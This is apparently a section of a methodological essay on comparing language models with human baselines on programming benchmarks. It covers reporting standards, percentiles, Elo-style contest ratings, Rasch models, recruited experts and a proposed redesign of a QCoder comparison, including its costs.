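McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard in consultation with 23 experts. It covers tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but its section on human baselines would suit a programming benchmark just as well. Researchers who follow it in full report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
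- how much time people had, how much they used, and what resources they had, such as internet access
- what motivated them to do well, such as payment
- the human result with a margin of error, and a reason for the choice of statistic
- any important difference between the human test and the model's

Researchers should use the same statistic for humans and models wherever possible. If they compare a model's mean with the best human score, they should explain why. One possible reason is having few experts per task, as Jaffe and Sherburn did.

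Researchers without a human baseline must explain why they have none and offer another reference point, such as a stronger model's score or a threshold that a panel of experts considers worrying.

Mikuriya and colleagues report where their human programs came from and roughly how many there were per problem. They don't give the number of people, their qualifications, the time limit or a margin of error. They weren't writing to meet this standard, and large AI companies fall short of it too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Many details appeared inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three reports.

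### Percentiles

A paper that has a score for each person can report the whole distribution instead of its mean, so readers can see how many people the model beat. If it also separates the scores by experience, it might show that the model is at the 90th percentile of newcomers but the 30th percentile of researchers, which is much more informative than a lead over everyone's average.

The groups can be very small. Only twelve people in QCoder's August 2024 survey had research or work experience in the field, so each would account for more than eight percentile points in that group. Percentiles also work best when everyone has attempted the same problems, but contestants often skip some.

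A percentile from one contest doesn't carry over to another. *Idea First, Code Later* reports that models' percentiles varied from contest to contest because the problems and the number of teams differed. It also reports that only a few models reached a high rank in any single contest.

### Contest ratings

Ratings are meant to put people from different contests on one scale. The site Codeforces uses a version of Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two contestants have ratings a and b, the probability that the first finishes ahead of the second is

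1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

With equal ratings this is 50%. A lead of 200 points raises it to 76%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, applied this formula to language models. A bot submitted the models' programs to Codeforces' own judge, and the researchers worked out where each model would have ranked in 54 past contests. For each contest, they then looked for the rating r that satisfies

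m = Σᵢ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

where m is the model's rank and rᵢ is the rating of human contestant i. Each term is the probability that one person beats the model, so the sum is the number of people who should finish ahead of it. (The rank is really one higher, which hardly matters in a large contest.) For example, if 1,000 people rated 1,500 take part and 240 of them finish ahead of the model, its rating for that contest is about 1,700.

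OpenAI's o1-mini had an average rating of 1,578, above about 89% of human participants, although it solved only 27% of the problems on its first attempt. The success rate alone would have made the model look weak, but the rating shows that the problems were hard for people too.

A model's rating depends on how researchers simulate the contest. Quan and colleagues allowed eight submissions per problem, which they say may make the ratings slightly too low. They also assumed that models submit everything within the first minute. Codeforces rewards speed, so part of a model's rating reflects how fast it answers rather than how many problems it can solve.

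Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, measured the effect of three other choices, using five models and eight contests.

| What changed | Largest difference in rating | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program submitted first or last | 394 points | Qwen3 235B |
| Division of the contest | 1,122 | DeepSeek v3.1 |
| Run of the model, averaged over the contests | 349 | MiniMax-M2 |

When a researcher generates several programs for a problem before submitting any, the order of submission affects the model's penalties. The model gets none if the correct program goes first, but is penalised for every failed program if the correct one goes last. A rating difference of 394 points would turn an even match into one that the model should win about 91% of the time. Human results don't have this ambiguity, because the order in which people submitted their programs is already fixed.

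A single contest is also a poor basis for a rating. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one model performed above a 2,600 rating in one Codeforces round. In another, it solved no problems in eight attempts at each and was rated below 1,000. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points between contests. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points. With only three contests, a standard deviation of 400 would leave an uncertainty of about 230 points, so ratings would work poorly for a small site such as QCoder.

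### Estimating skill and difficulty together

Another method estimates the difficulty of every problem and the skill of everyone who tried it at the same time. *MathDuels* (2026) ranks language models on maths problems with the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing. A solver with skill s has a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d)))

of solving a problem with difficulty d. If skill and difficulty are equal, this is 50%, and if skill is one unit higher, it is 73%. Software searches for the combination of skills and difficulties that makes the observed successes and failures most probable.

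The Rasch model helps when people choose their own problems. Suppose 60% of the people who tried problem A solved it, and so did 60% of those who tried problem B, but B's group did better on everything else. The model then gives B a higher difficulty than A. It can also compare solvers who attempted different problems, provided there is enough overlap between the sets of problems people attempted.

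A simpler version is possible where a site has already rated its problems. On Codeforces, a problem's difficulty is the contestant rating that gives a 50% chance of solving it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) uses these difficulties to estimate a model's rating from the problems it solves and fails. A model that solves three-quarters of a set of problems rated 1,600 would have a rating of about 1,790, before an adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards a typical value. This version doesn't need a simulated ranking, so assumptions about the model's speed don't affect it.

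The weak point is the assumption that, once a solver's general skill is known, success on one problem doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this can fail when both problems depend on something other than general skill. QCoder's linked sub-problems are likely to break the assumption.

Researchers who give each problem a single difficulty also assume that people and models find the same problems hard. They can check this by estimating the difficulties separately from people's results and models' results. If the two sets of estimates disagree strongly, one skill scale can't describe both groups.

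### Recruited experts

Researchers who recruit participants can choose the people and the conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Such a sample makes sense for a test of general abilities, but most of these adults would solve no QCoder problems, so almost any model would beat them.

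The conditions under which people are tested can determine whether a model beats them. Kang and colleagues asked people 960 questions about images, each with two possible answers. People answered 66.9% correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models they tested, 13 beat people under the first conditions and only six under the second.

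Kang and colleagues recommend the second set as standard because it is closest to how models take the test. But even a careful protocol can lower people's scores. On V*, a benchmark for finding small details in large images, their participants scored at most 60.6%, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. The two tests differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that their participants couldn't zoom in. A similar mistake in programming would be to deny people the Qiskit documentation because the model has no internet access, when the model may have learned the documentation in training.

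### Entering a live contest

A model that enters a live contest faces new problems under the same rules as the human contestants, and its result can be compared with the full ranking. The IOI awards gold medals to about the top twelfth of contestants, so even its medal thresholds give some information about how human scores are distributed.

The main weakness is that nobody can repeat the test. Ficek and colleagues ran their system once at IOI 2026, on a small set of problems that became public afterwards. They had used the 2025 problems to choose their methods, so rerunning the system on those would not have been a fair substitute. Contest organisers may also not want AI entrants. Quan and colleagues used only past contests, in line with a Codeforces rule restricting AI use.

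### QCoder redesigned

A better comparison on QCoder would begin with a precise claim, written down before anyone runs the model. For example:

*On QCoder's 58 problems, the model's average success rate with one submission is higher than the first-submission rate of contestants who have never done research or held a job in quantum information.*

This fixes the problems, the people, the statistic and the number of attempts, so nobody can choose the most flattering version afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines, also tells researchers to justify the sample size and state the smallest difference they could detect. Restricting the test to the 29 problems newer than the model's training data would raise the smallest detectable difference from about 24 points to about 34, under the assumptions of Miller's example. It is probably better to use all 58 problems and report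 the newer ones separately as a check for contamination.

The researchers would then split people by experience. The organisers could put the questions from their August 2024 survey on the registration form for future contests. With the existing data, researchers could group contestants by their results in one contest and compare each group with the model on the next, if the data link programs to people. They shouldn't use the same problems for both steps, because some contestants would land in the strong group through luck on those problems and make the group look better than it is.

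The researchers would report each group's first-submission rate and eventual solve rate, and plot the share of problems solved against the number of submissions for both people and the model. Because a solved problem would stay solved, the model's curve could not dip the way o3's does in Mikuriya and colleagues' chart. People who gave up would stay in the calculation as failures, since dropping them would leave only the most persistent contestants at the later points.

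The results might look like this invented example.

| Submissions allowed | Newcomers | Experienced contestants | Model, average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 35% | 64% | 70% |
| 5 | 48% | 80% | 75% |
| 15 | 55% | 88% | 77% |

The model beats newcomers throughout. It beats experienced contestants with one or two submissions but loses to them with five or more. A single average over all contestants would hide this change.

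Ten runs with up to 15 submissions per problem would require at most 8,700 programs. If a single run has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, as in the earlier illustration, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The researchers would publish one row per problem, listing the problem's series, the human rates and the model's rate, so that anyone could calculate a paired margin of error.

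Researchers should also run every human program through the same judge as the model's programs, and separate out any that passed in the contest but now crash because Qiskit has changed.

Until someone does this, the published data support a sentence such as:

*In one run with one attempt per problem, o3 solved 38 of 58 QCoder problems (65.5%), while programs by contestants of unknown experience, which may be first drafts or final versions, had an average success rate of 40.0%.*

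They do not support this one:

*o3 is better at quantum programming than human programmers.*

The second sentence extends the result from 58 contest problems to all of quantum programming, and from contest entrants to everyone who programs. Even "o3 beats the average contestant" overstates the result, because the average is over programs rather than people.

### Cost and age

Doing all this is expensive, and one could object that few researchers can afford it and that the results will soon be out of date. In an invented model report, McCaslin and colleagues describe 15 experts who have eight hours each and earn $200 an hour, which comes to as much as $24,000 before bonuses. At the same rate, 30 specialists who each spent an hour on each of 50 quantum problems would cost $300,000.

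Dividing the problems among participants makes this much cheaper. In the main online study by Kang and colleagues, each person answered 240 of the 960 questions, and each question still had at least four answers under each set of conditions. Giving each QCoder problem to three specialists for an hour each would take 174 hours and cost about $35,000. Each specialist would need to take whole series of problems, because the later parts of a series build on the earlier ones.

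A small baseline can still show whether a model beats the average expert when the gap between them is large. If five experts take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for their average extends about 25 points either side. If they average 60%, a model that scores 95% is clearly ahead, but one that scores 80% may not be. Readers can judge this if the researchers report the number of experts and the spread of their scores.

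*PICon* (2026), which tests how consistently chatbots play a human character, has a modest baseline of this kind. Its researchers recruited 63 people over two weeks, partly by having participants bring in others, and stopped when the averages no longer changed significantly from one wave of recruits to the next. They acknowledge that this method limits how representative the group is. Their stopping rule is also fairly weak, because each enlarged group includes all the earlier participants, so its averages can hardly differ much from the previous ones. Stopping once the margin of error is small enough would be safer. But readers know how the researchers recruited the group and can decide how far to trust the result.

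The objection about age applies more to models than to people. McCaslin and colleagues point out that human performance is a steadier reference point than the scores of the latest models. Researchers can run a new model on the same problems and compare it with existing human results, although contamination becomes more likely as the problems get older. Human results from before AI assistants became common may even become more valuable, since it is now hard to ensure without supervision that people work unaided. If models come to far outperform experts on a task, a human baseline is no longer informative, and McCaslin and colleagues accept this as a reason to leave it out.

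Much of what is missing from the QCoder comparison would require no new participants or model runs, only some of the researchers' time.

| Missing from the QCoder paper | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Number of people behind the programs | Counting them, if the archive links programs to accounts |
| Whether the average uses first or final versions | One sentence |
| First-submission and eventual solve rates | Recalculation, if the archive marks which versions went to the judge |
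| Human and model results for each problem | Publishing figures the researchers must already have |
| Time limit and permitted tools | Copying the contest rules |
| Margin of error | A calculation |
| Repeated runs of the model | Computing costs |
| Contestants' experience | A question on the next registration form |
| Results from specialists | Recruitment and payment |

The first six items are free with archived submissions.
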